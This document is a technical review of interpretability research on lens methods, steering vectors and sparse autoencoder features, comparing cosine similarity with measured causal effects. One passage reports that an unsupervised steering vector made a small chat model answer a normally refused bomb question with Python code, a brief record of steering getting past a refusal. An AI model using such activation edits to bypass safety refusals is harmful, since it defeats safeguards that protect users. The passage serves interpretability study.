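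Training a probe can also produce the wrong direction for information that the model does use. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested how Qwen3-8B keeps track of changing facts. Patching along the direction with the highest decoding accuracy had much less effect than patching along one computed from average states, which decoded slightly worse but recovered most of the effect of patching the whole state. A probe can rely on any pattern that separates its training examples, including patterns that later layers don't use. Similarly, the SAE features that best detect a concept are often not the ones that best produce it.

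### What a better lens can repair

Some failures of the logit lens arise only because intermediate and final states use different coordinates. The tuned lens repairs these with a learned matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ for each layer, which translate its states before unembedding:

tuned(zₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗzₗ + bₗ))

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ until the result resembles the model's final prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens produced sensible predictions. Oskin found that using the wrong coordinates can also hide information about connections between components in the middle of a network. When Oskin described what one component writes in terms of the unembedding and what the next component reads in the coordinates of its own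 layer, the connection strengths had a correlation of −0.02. The correlation was 0.28 when both were described in the coordinates of the reading layer.

A correct translation of a hidden state doesn't show whether later layers use the information. The tuned lens is trained on intact runs, where a state may predict the output only because both depend on the same earlier word. For example, if the state at the line break and the final word both depend on "fright", a trained lens could learn to read the rhyme from the line break even in a model that doesn't use it there. The tuned-lens paper reports that the features with the most influence on the lens also tend to influence the model, but the researchers needed interventions to establish this.

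The Jacobian lens goes further because it takes the later layers into account. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the vector for token t at layer l as

v_t = J̄ₗᵀ u_t

where u_t includes the gain of the final normalization, and J̄ₗ is the Jacobian from layer l to the final state, averaged over many contexts and positions. The dot product of v_t with a small change in the state is the average first-order effect on the token's score, before the final normalization rescales the stream. The lens thus measures an average total effect where the logit lens measures only a direct one. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), researchers use these dot products to list the tokens that a direction makes a model more or less disposed to produce.

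*MicroLens* (2026) tested both lenses by editing a model's activations. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first work out "Texas" and then "Austin". The researchers replaced Texas with California in the activation at the "Dallas" token, using the directions that each lens assigns to the two names. With the Jacobian lens, the model answered with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, as often as when they copied the whole activation from a prompt about Oakland. With the logit lens, it did so in 38%. For countries and their capitals, the Jacobian lens succeeded in 98% of pairs and the logit lens in 25%.

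Even the better lens, the Jacobian lens, did not distinguish places where the model uses "Texas" from places where it doesn't. From layer 23, it also showed "Texas" at the last token of the prompt, but making the same replacement there produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs for US states and 22% for countries. On the Dallas question, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". The edit still affected the output, but it came too late or in the wrong place to change the step from state to capital.

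*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measured how much a change in a lens reading can differ from the change in behaviour. The researchers patched components of a model with activations from a prompt involving a different language. Patching the attention output at layer 39 clearly moved the lens reading towards the other language, but it changed the model's choice to the predicted answer in only 1 of 80 pairs. Patching the whole residual stream at that layer changed the choice in 29 of them. In another comparison, three components shifted the reading by similar amounts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63), but shifted the model's preference for the other prompt's answer over a distractor by 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35. The correlations between the two shifts across trials were 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08.

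## Angles between steering vectors and their effects

In 2024, researchers found about 800 mutually orthogonal steering vectors that each made a small chat model write code. Nadaf's function vectors had shown that cosine similarity poorly predicts which vectors transfer between prompts. The code vectors are a more extreme case, because their effects were nearly the same even though the cosine similarity between any two of them was zero.

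### Hundreds of perpendicular code vectors

The researchers used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. They started with a method that finds steering vectors without examples of the desired behaviour. It searches for a vector of fixed length that, when added to the residual stream at layer 8, changes the activations at layer 16 as much as possible. One such vector, of length 7, made the model answer in Python. When asked how to build a bomb, a question it normally refuses, the model defined a Python class called "Bomb".

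They then used gradient descent to find substitutes for this vector, training each one to reproduce the layer-16 activations that the original had caused on the bomb question. After every training step, they removed any component along the original vector or the substitutes already found. The first 800 or so substitutes made the model write code, mostly in Python. With substitutes found after about the 1,000th, the model mostly refused the question or answered it without code. After 1,558 vectors, the search returned vectors of almost zero length.

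For roughly the first 700 substitutes, the KL divergence from the original vector's predictions was close to zero at the last token of the bomb question. The effect also appeared on other prompts. The same search seemed to find about 800 substitutes for a vector that made the model answer as an alien species, and about 800 for a vector that made it pose science problems. The evidence for these two sets is weaker, because fewer of the substitutes had a KL divergence near zero and the researchers relied on reading the outputs.

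The substitutes were much longer than the original, at about 20. When the researchers shortened some of them to 7, the model refused the question as usual. The substitutes therefore had less effect per unit of length than the original, a difference that cosines don't measure.

### One shared direction or many

One proposed explanation was that the model has a single direction d for code and that every substitute contains a little of it. Perpendicular vectors can share a component in this way, but only a small one. If the vectors vᵢ are all perpendicular to each other, then

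Σᵢ cos²(vᵢ, d) ≤ 1

At most 11 perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with a direction d, while 800 can each have a cosine of 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of only 0.7 along d. If that component causes the whole effect, adding a vector of length 0.7 in the direction d should also make the model write code. We would even know d, because the normalized sum of 800 perpendicular vectors with equal cosines at this limit is exactly d.

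Averaging the substitutes gives a partial test. If every substitute has a component of 0.7 along d, their average does too, and it should work as well as they do. But the average of the first 20 made the model refuse, and the average of the first three made it answer the question without writing code.

Averaging also shortens the vectors, so the failure of the averages may not rule out a shared direction. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length a has length a/√n, which is about 4.5 for 20 vectors of length 20. Single substitutes had already failed at length 7. When the researchers multiplied the averages by √n to restore the length, the model wrote code again.

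This result counts against the idea that the 800 substitutes work in unrelated ways. In the rescaled average of 20, each substitute contributes a length of only 4.5, which would probably be too little on its own, but the contributions add up to a working vector. However, the result doesn't support the simplest shared-direction explanation, in which the model's response is a linear function of the component along d alone. Averaging shortens the vector without changing that component, so the response must depend on something other than that component.

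Another explanation is that the layers between 8 and 16 turn perpendicular inputs into nearly parallel outputs, which can happen when their Jacobian stretches some directions much more than others. One reader of the results tested this by steering the model on an unrelated question about feeding a cat. The layer-16 activations had high cosines with each other for most of the code vectors, but low ones for random vectors. High cosines would have been guaranteed on the bomb question, because the researchers had trained the substitutes to produce matching layer-16 activations on it. The match on a new question shows that the substitutes have more in common than their training prompt, but it doesn't show why the later layers treat them alike. One possible reason is that they share a component.

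The substitutes might also be artificial inputs that exploit the model's weaknesses and don't correspond to anything it uses in ordinary text. Their unusual length supports this explanation, but their success on other prompts makes it less likely. Checking whether ordinary coding prompts produce activations along these vectors would help test it.

Perpendicular substitutes are not always easy to find. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At layers 14 and 15, they also trained vectors that had to stay perpendicular to the original ones, and neither performed as well as the original. This doesn't prove that no such substitutes exist, because their search was harder than the one for code vectors. Its only training signal was whether answers were correct,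 whereas the search for code vectors had a complete set of activations to match.

### Why behaviour may not determine the vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors must have the same effect in any language model. They call two steering vectors v and v′ observationally equivalent if

F(h(x) + αv) = F(h(x) + αv′)  for all prompts x and strengths α

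where h(x) is the hidden state and F stands for all later layers. A vector is identifiable if only its own multiples are equivalent to it. Their main argument that steering vectors are not identifiable has three steps:

1. For small α, steering changes the logits by about αJ(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the later layers.
2. Some vectors v₀ may satisfy J(x)v₀ = 0. They form the null space of J(x), whose dimension is the width of the stream minus the rank of J(x).
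3. For any such v₀ and any number β, J(x)(v + βv₀) = J(x)v. Infinitely many vectors with different directions therefore have the same first-order effect.

The second step requires the Jacobian to have a null space. A typical Jacobian has about 50,000 rows, one per token, and 4,000 columns, so its rank can be as high as 4,000, which would leave no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the effective rank to be much lower because outputs vary along relatively few dimensions. The eigenvalues that Wang and colleagues measured support this, but a low effective rank still allows directions with small, nonzero effects, and a long enough step along one of them could change the output.

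The definition also requires equivalence on every prompt, but each prompt has its own Jacobian. If one prompt has J = (1, 0) and another has J = (0, 1), each Jacobian has a null space, but only the zero vector belongs to both. The argument therefore shows that many vectors have nearly the same effect near one state, but not that they are exactly equivalent across all prompts and strengths. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the linear approximation is formally valid only near a reference point.

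They also argue from changes of coordinates like those at the output layer. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates, the steering vector v becomes Av in the equivalent model. The coordinates of a steering vector are therefore partly arbitrary, but this doesn't mean that one fixed model contains two vectors with the same effect.

### The orthogonal-perturbation experiment

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their prediction on the style traits of formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, they computed v as the average difference across 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message on the same topic. They drew random vectors v⊥ perpendicular to v and generated text for 100 new prompts with v, with v + v⊥ and with v⊥ alone. They scored each text for the trait from 0 to 1, based mainly on marker words.

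They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. The table gives averages over ten random vectors.

| | Cohen's d between v and v + v⊥ | Correlation of their scores | Effect of v⊥ alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
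| Qwen2.5-3B, humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

The last column contradicts Venkatesh and Kurapath's theory, though they treat all of these results as support for it. If v⊥ lay in the null space, adding it to v would change nothing, and using it alone would have no effect. But random vectors scored as high as the trait vector. The most likely reason is that v had little specific effect on this score, in which case v, v + v⊥ and v⊥ would all get similar scores whether or not v⊥ affects the later layers' output.

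It is also unclear how Venkatesh and Kurapath constructed v + v⊥. They chose the size of the added component so that the sum would be about as long as v, but adding a perpendicular component always makes a vector longer. So either the component was small, which would make the similar scores unsurprising, or they rescaled the sum. The code vectors are better evidence that different directions can have similar effects, because the original vector visibly changed the output and the comparison included the model's predictions.

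### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

A researcher who wants one vector per trait has to add an assumption. Venkatesh and Kurapath list four that would be sufficient under further conditions:

- The traits vary independently of each other and do not follow a normal distribution, so independent component analysis can separate them.
- The true vector is sparse, meaning that most of its coordinates are zero.
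- The researcher observes the same trait in several settings where the accidental correlations differ.
- The vectors at successive layers are related in a known way.

They don't test whether any of these holds in practice. Sparsity in particular depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the stream would usually turn a sparse vector into one with no zeros.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that, without a suitable assumption, a method may recover the vectors for a set of concepts only up to an unknown linear map. It could then return "formality plus politeness" and "formality minus politeness" instead of a separate vector for each trait. Both pairs span the same plane, but each mixed vector changes both traits. The paper proves that a sparsity condition rules out such mixtures, leaving only the order and scale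 of the vectors undetermined.

These assumptions help a researcher choose one vector, but they don't change the model. If v₀ doesn't affect the later layers' output, v + v₀ has the same effect as v, even when there are good reasons to prefer v.

### Two mechanisms or one with an inert part

Two perpendicular steering vectors can have the same effect and work in the same way. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the later layers respond only to the first. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but they have the same effect because they share the active part (1, 0) and differ only in the second coordinate, which has no effect.

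It would be misleading to say that this model has two ways of producing the behaviour. The vectors use two mechanisms only if they act through different later computations, for example if one activates an attention head and the other an MLP. Disabling the head would then stop the first vector from producing the behaviour, but not the second. Neither the angle between the vectors nor the similarity of their outputs can show whether they act through different computations.

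Sinii and colleagues found two steering vectors that worked by different mechanisms. They trained one vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each in a separate run, and most of the vectors improved accuracy on mathematics problems. The last layer's vector acted mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt without steering produced about 75% of that vector's accuracy gain. The vector for the second-to-last layer worked partly through the last layer's MLP, and it lost some of its benefit when added after that MLP.

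They also tracked how each vector's effect on the stream changed from layer to layer. At a distant layer, this effect was nearly perpendicular to the vector they had trained for that layer. At the end of the model, however, the average changes produced by vectors from all starting layers but the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other. The change produced by the last-layer vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. These final angles did reflect the difference in mechanism, but measuring them required running the steered model.

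The researchers reported no comparable test for the code vectors. The substitutes had to be longer, which would fit a small active part combined with a large inert one. Finding 800 directions is not evidence that the model has 800 separate mechanisms until someone traces the substitutes through later components.

### Edits from different interpretability methods

Substitute vectors come from a search for unusual solutions, so they don't show whether ordinary methods also find different directions. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, in four models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama3-8b. An intervention succeeded if the topic's word appeared in the model's continuation of an open-ended prompt such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished".

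To turn readouts into interventions, they converted the hidden state into a list of scores, raised the topic's score above all others, and converted the result back. For the logit lens, the scores are logits, and an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix converts them back. For a sparse autoencoder, the scores are feature activations, and the decoder converts them back. Probes and ordinary steering vectors are added directly to the state. In every case, the edit is the difference between the new state and the old one.

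The logit lens and the tuned lens produced edits in similar directions, as did probes and steering vectors. SAE edits were somewhat similar to those of probes and steering vectors, but almost perpendicular to those of both lenses, even when all the methods succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the lenses find directions that make the model produce a word next, whereas the other methods may favour directions that represent words already in the text.

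Part of the angle may come from reconstruction error rather than the topic. An SAE doesn't reconstruct the original state exactly, so its edit includes an error even when the researcher changes no feature. The approximate inverse for the lenses may add another error. If two edits shared a topic component of length 1 but had errors of length 3, perpendicular to that component and to each other, their cosine would be 0.1. To separate the topic's effect from the error, a researcher could take each method's edited state and subtract the state it reconstructs when the topic's score is unchanged.

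The success measure is also broad, since it counts any mention of the word, and it missed a difference that stronger edits revealed. In the yoga examples, the lenses made the models repeat words such as "yoga", while the other methods made them repeat unrelated phrases.

Methods that use the same examples agree much more closely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared average differences with the weights of logistic regression probes for two personality traits, compassion and honesty. The average cosine across layers was between 0.94 and 0.99 for both traits in Llama and for compassion in Qwen, but 0.80 for honesty in Qwen. The result therefore depends little on which of these two formulas is used, but both could still share an error that comes from the examples.

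### Agreement among training examples

Cosines are more useful for judging whether a set of examples can produce a reliable vector. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets about personality, ethics and potentially dangerous behaviour. One dataset measures a preference for immediate rewards with choices such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

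For each question, the researchers ran the model once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the other answer, and recorded the activations a⁺ and a⁻ at layer 13. The steering vector s is the average of the differences Δᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ over 250 questions. Directional agreement is the average cosine between these differences and s:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(Δᵢ, s)

They then added s to the stream on 500 new questions and measured how far the logit difference moved towards the matching answer. On about a third of the questions, it moved the wrong way. Across datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions where the logit difference moved the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) reports that agreement's rank correlations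 with both measures were statistically significant.

Some of the correlation with effect size follows from the vectors' lengths. If all differences have length 1, the agreement equals the length of their average, so a dataset with an agreement of 0.8 gives a vector twice as long as one with 0.4, and adding it at the same multiplier is a larger intervention. Braun also found that the individual differences tended to be longer in the more steerable datasets. Length is less likely to explain the share of questions where the effect has the wrong sign, because, to first order, lengthening a vector increases its effect on each question without changing the sign.

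This use of cosine differs from comparing two finished steering vectors. Adding a question's own difference Δᵢ to aᵢ⁻ gives exactly aᵢ⁺, which amounts to activation patching. If the differences point in similar directions, their average approximates this patch on most questions. Their agreement therefore measures how well one vector can replace many changes that the model itself produces, measured in the same layer by the same procedure. The cosine between two finished vectors has no such link to the model's own states, and later layers may ignore the component in which the vectors differ.

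Agreement can be low even when there are enough examples. If each difference were a common direction plus independent noise, an agreement of about 0.3 would still allow the average of 250 differences to have a cosine of 0.98 with the common direction. In Braun's data, vectors from 150 questions already had a cosine above 0.95 with vectors from 500 questions in most datasets. Steering still failed on many questions, which suggests that for some behaviours no single direction works for every question.

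Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They compared directional agreement with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of s divided by the variance within the two sets of activations. They also compared it with intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy.

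| | Correlation with steerability in the six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Steerability here is the slope of the average logit difference as the multiplier increases. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations from a known behaviour direction and random interfering features. In these activations, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. They suggest that steering works when the average recovers the direction the model uses, but note that the evidence from real models is only correlational.

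These correlations describe whole datasets and don't help much in predicting single cases. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared pairs of test examples by the cosine between their difference vectors and by the steering strength at which the target concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034, so examples with similar difference vectors were no more likely than other pairs to respond at similar strengths.

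### When finished vectors can be compared

Braun and colleagues also varied the prompts they used to compute each vector, for instance by adding instructions or worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different types of prompt had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type clearly steered better than the others. The vectors' average effects across datasets were strongly correlated, above 0.8 for many pairs. On individual questions, however, the correlations varied widely and some were negative, so vectors with similar average effects differed in which questions they influenced.

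Steering vectors can have fairly high cosine similarity to each other without affecting the model's behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors for the same kind of hint, computed from different sets of questions. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the cosines between these vectors were 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them did not change the model's behaviour.

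Comparing steering vectors works better when the researcher knows how similar two vectors for the same concept would be. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) split ten speakers into two halves and computed emotion directions in a speech model from each half. The two directions for anger had a cosine of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. The two for happiness had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between happiness and surprise. For sadness, the cosine between the two directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the nearest other emotion. These margins separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not, and the researchers had them before generating any audio. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers, so cosines computed without the split would have been misleading.

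## Sparse autoencoder features: direction and measured effect

A sparse autoencoder gives a researcher tens of thousands of fixed directions at a single layer, far too many to test every pair by intervention. Cosines between decoder directions are a substitute that takes much less compute, but they don't measure co-activation, which Suvorikova and colleagues showed is a separate factor in whether ablating two features has similar effects. Several studies have compared these cosines with the effects of ablation or steering across many features. In one, the cosines missed most of the strong effects, but in others they predicted effects fairly well.

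### How one feature produces another

Droste and colleagues looked for the features that produce a given feature one layer later. They searched for triples consisting of a state feature already in the residual stream before the layer, an update feature in the output of the layer's MLP, and a target feature that appears in the stream afterwards. In an invented example, the state feature stands for a landmark, the update for Italy and the target for Rome.

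The researchers trained a separate SAE for each of the three places around layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and ran the model on 20 million tokens. They scored each triple by how much more active the target was when the state and update features occurred together than their separate associations with it would predict. After discarding rare combinations, they had 262,735 triples. To test a triple, they took tokens on which the state and update features were both active, subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP output, and recomputed the target's activation:

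effect = (mean target activation − mean after ablation) / standard deviation of the target's activation

An effect counted as strong if its size was at least 2, as it was for 38,125 triples. The table shows how well these triples could be found from the cosine between the update's and the target's decoder directions.

| Minimum update–target cosine | Triples selected | Share of these that are strong (precision) | Share of all strong triples found (recall) |
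|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262,735 | 14.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5,855 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| 0.7 | 3,211 | 70.2% | 5.9% |

A strong effect is almost five times as likely when the cosine is high, but a low cosine is poor evidence that there is no effect. Also accepting a high cosine between the state and the target raises recall only to 12% at a threshold of 0.7, and even at a threshold of 0.4, the cosines would miss 62.1% of the strong triples. A researcher could use the cosines to choose candidates for ablation, but not to identify every case in which one feature produces another.

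Droste and colleagues explain the low-cosine cases as joint effects. Suppose a target becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and the state feature supplies 0.8 and the update 0.5. Neither is enough alone, so removing the update switches the target off even though it supplied the smaller part. In a separate test on 4,096 highly ranked pairs, ablating the state feature changed the update feature by at least 2 standard deviations in 91.9% of cases. State features therefore often influence what the MLP adds. But the main experiment ablated only the update, so it can't show how much each target depended on the combination.

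The SAE itself offers another explanation. No later layer lies between the MLP output and the target feature. Let wₜ be the target's encoder vector, which the SAE uses to detect the feature, and let the update feature have the activation hᵤ and the decoder direction dᵤ. Ablating the update changes the input to the target feature by

−hᵤ (wₜ · dᵤ)

The target's decoder direction dₜ does not appear in this expression. If dₜ = (1, 0), dᵤ = (0, 1) and wₜ = (1, 1), the decoder cosine is 0, but the ablation still has a direct effect on the target. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes the general point that overlaps among decoder directions need not match overlaps between encoder and decoder vectors, which determine how features interfere when the SAE encodes an activation. Comparing encoder with decoder vectors takes as little compute as the decoder cosine and might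 have found more of the strong triples.

The threshold for a strong effect is also lower than it sounds. Each SAE allows 100 of its 33,024 features to be active on a token, or 0.3%. A feature with an activation of 10 on 0.3% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.55, so a drop from 10 to 8.9 would count as strong.

The cosine performed better on Gemma-3-4B. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-scoring of the model's 231,198 triples, and 12,139 of those had strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong triples and below 0.4 in 18.9%. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines included 68.2% of the strong ones. The 30,000 with the highest state–target cosines included only 13.8%, about what a random choice of 30,000 would include. The two models also differ in their SAEs and in how the researchers selected triples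 for testing, so model size may not be the reason for the better result.

### Features that detect and features that act

All these effects are changes in another SAE feature. To predict how a feature affects the model's text, researchers often apply the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction and list the highest-scoring tokens. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested when such a list describes what the feature does. They computed two scores using each feature's top 20 tokens.

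The input score measures how well the list describes the text that activates the feature. The researchers took 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and found the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.

The output score comes from an intervention. The researchers ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature there. They then found the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions and computed

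P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. If the intervention raises a listed token's probability from almost zero to 0.8 and makes it the top-ranked token, the score is about 0.8.

Among 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input and output scores were rarely both high. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero, and those in between had low scores on both. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had the top tokens "PRIMARY", "Primary" and other spellings of the word. It was active on such words and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been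 "primary". A feature in layer 22 had the top tokens "hair" and "hairs", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

Much of this difference comes from which layer a feature is in. The logit lens captures a feature's direct effect, which accounts for most of a late feature's effect. But an early feature has many layers after it, and these can turn a feature for "primary" into a prediction of what follows that word. A few features scored high on both measures, but they too tended to promote words that follow their top token. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

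Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for steering. They counted how many listed tokens appeared in each generated text of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random didn't help. Choosing late layers accounts for only part of the gain, since features in those layers averaged about 0.8 before any filtering. Some agreement between the output score and the count is expected, because both use the same 20 listed tokens.

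AxBench, a steering benchmark, gives a more independent test. It rates each text on whether it contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction, then combines the three ratings into one score. The table gives results for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench's developers reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
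| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering the features produced a gain of 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 over the rerun, which used the same instructions and judge. The paper describes the gain as two- to threefold because it compares the filtered features with the developers' figures. The filter also drops concepts whose features scored badly, whereas the figures for the other methods cover all concepts. Choosing features by their measured effect clearly helped, but prompting worked about twice as well.

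Decoder geometry predicts effects better for features that stand for a single token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) selected features whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other. It found 2,872 such features across the 32 layers of a Llama model, all of which were active on their token at least once in the test text. Ablating the feature lowered that token's logit in 88.3% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the sign were random. The logit changed by more than 0.1 in 69.7% of cases, but a change of 0.1 alters a token's odds by only about 10%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that cosine similarity predicts the sign of the effect than that it predicts a large effect.

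### Matched features that never become active

Researchers also use cosine similarity to check whether an SAE has found a known feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this practice on a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 inputs into eight dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. After training, it represented 22 of the inputs and dropped the other ten. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the eight-dimensional activations and matched each of the 22 inputs to the SAE feature with the most similar direction. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as is common, and counted a match as correct if the absolute value was at least 0.90.

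For each match, Bal switched on one input alone, ablated the matched SAE feature, and compared the drop in that input's reconstruction with the average change in the others. The ratio of the two is the ablation specificity. Bal called a match causally inert if the SAE feature was never active when its input was present, because ablating the feature could then change nothing.

| | Well-trained SAE, 4 features active at a time | Degraded SAE, 13 active at a time |
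|---|---|---|
| Inputs with a match of at least 0.90, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Inert matches among these | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation of cosine with log specificity, where the feature was active | 0.86 | 0.47 |

The paper's abstract gives a much higher rate, with up to 77% of features that pass the 0.90 threshold in a degraded SAE being inert. That figure comes from an earlier training run in which 17 of all 22 best matches were inert, but only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90. The rates in the table are the relevant ones for matches a researcher would have accepted.

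The five inert matches had nearly perfect absolute cosines, from 0.986 to 0.9998, and all had the same cause. When two inputs rarely occur together, a model can save space by giving them opposite directions, say (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The SAE then learns one feature with the direction (1, 0). Its activation can't be negative, so the feature is active for the first input and never for the second. Both inputs still count as found, because each has an absolute cosine of 1 with the feature.

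In the well-trained SAE, inputs 1 and 8 formed such a pair, and both matched SAE feature 78. Ablating this feature had a specificity of 535 for input 1 and exactly 0 for input 8. But subtracting the feature's direction, rather than adding it as steering normally does, raised the reconstruction of input 8 with a specificity of 310. The direction therefore controls input 8, although the feature would be useless for detecting that input.

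Bal's first steering code did not account for the sign of the match and always pushed the matched feature in the positive direction. In one test, the true match had a weight of −0.82. The push drove the reconstruction below zero, where the model's output function cuts off all values, so the measured effect was exactly 0. With the correct sign, the effect was positive. An intervention can miss a real effect because of an earlier matching error.

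Discarding the sign also caused the inert matches. The signed cosine between input 8 and SAE feature 78 is −0.9997, so one would correctly expect the input not to activate the feature. Comparing signed cosines would have identified all five cases before any ablation. It would not identify a feature that has the right direction but repeatedly fails to rank among the few features allowed to be active. Bal found one borderline case of this kind, with a cosine of 0.924. Whether it was inert depended on how a particular computer rounded numbers.

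Bal also applied the audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a match above a lowered threshold of 0.5. One of the seven matches was inert, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. A single SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, among them astronomy, cryptography and law, so a feature can be the nearest by cosine to several concepts and still match none of them well.

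### Overlapping directions with unrelated meanings

If two features' decoder directions overlap, steering with one feature should partly steer with the other, just as moving a token along one semantic axis also shifted it along overlapping axes. For example, if the cosine between the two directions is 0.4, a step of length 10 along one moves the residual stream by 4 along the other, regardless of what the features mean.

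Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Signal in the Noise*, using 180 target features from Pythia-70M and 480 from GPT-2 small. They paired these with features whose descriptions, written by GPT-4o-mini, seemed unrelated, measuring relatedness by the cosine between the descriptions' text embeddings. They then grouped the pairs by the cosine between decoder directions, steered with the unrelated feature in contexts that suited the target, and measured how far the next-token predictions moved towards the target's typical tokens.

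The movement was larger for pairs with higher decoder cosines, and regressions that controlled for similarity of meaning gave the same result. The effects were much weaker in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-70M. In one Pythia example, the target was a feature for geographical locations and the steering feature responded to certain surnames. After the prompt "In the next week, we will go to", steering raised the probability of "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points and of "London" by 1.2.

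Decoder cosine therefore predicts a side effect that the descriptions would not. Such overlaps are uncommon. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of feature pairs had a cosine below 0.1. Another weakness is that the main outcome measure gives partial credit to any token whose embedding is similar to that of a target token. In a GPT-2 example, the target was expressions of sadness, but the words that gained probability after the text "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly" were "grateful", "blessed" and "excited". Gong and colleagues report the same general pattern for a second measure, which counts only the probability of the target tokens.

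Some of the geometry may also reflect relations between features that their one-line descriptions leave out. Surnames and cities, for instance, are both proper nouns. GPT-5-mini compared 3,800 high-overlap pairs with low-overlap pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar, and judged the high-overlap pair more related 64.3% of the time.

The relation between overlap and effect depended on the steering vector. In another test, Gong and colleagues replaced decoder directions with gradients computed from the tokens that activate each feature most. The effects were about ten times as large but hardly varied with the decoder cosine. The target feature's own gradient worked less well than those of the supposedly unrelated features. The cosine measured the overlap between decoder directions, so it was little help in predicting the effects of vectors that pointed in other directions.

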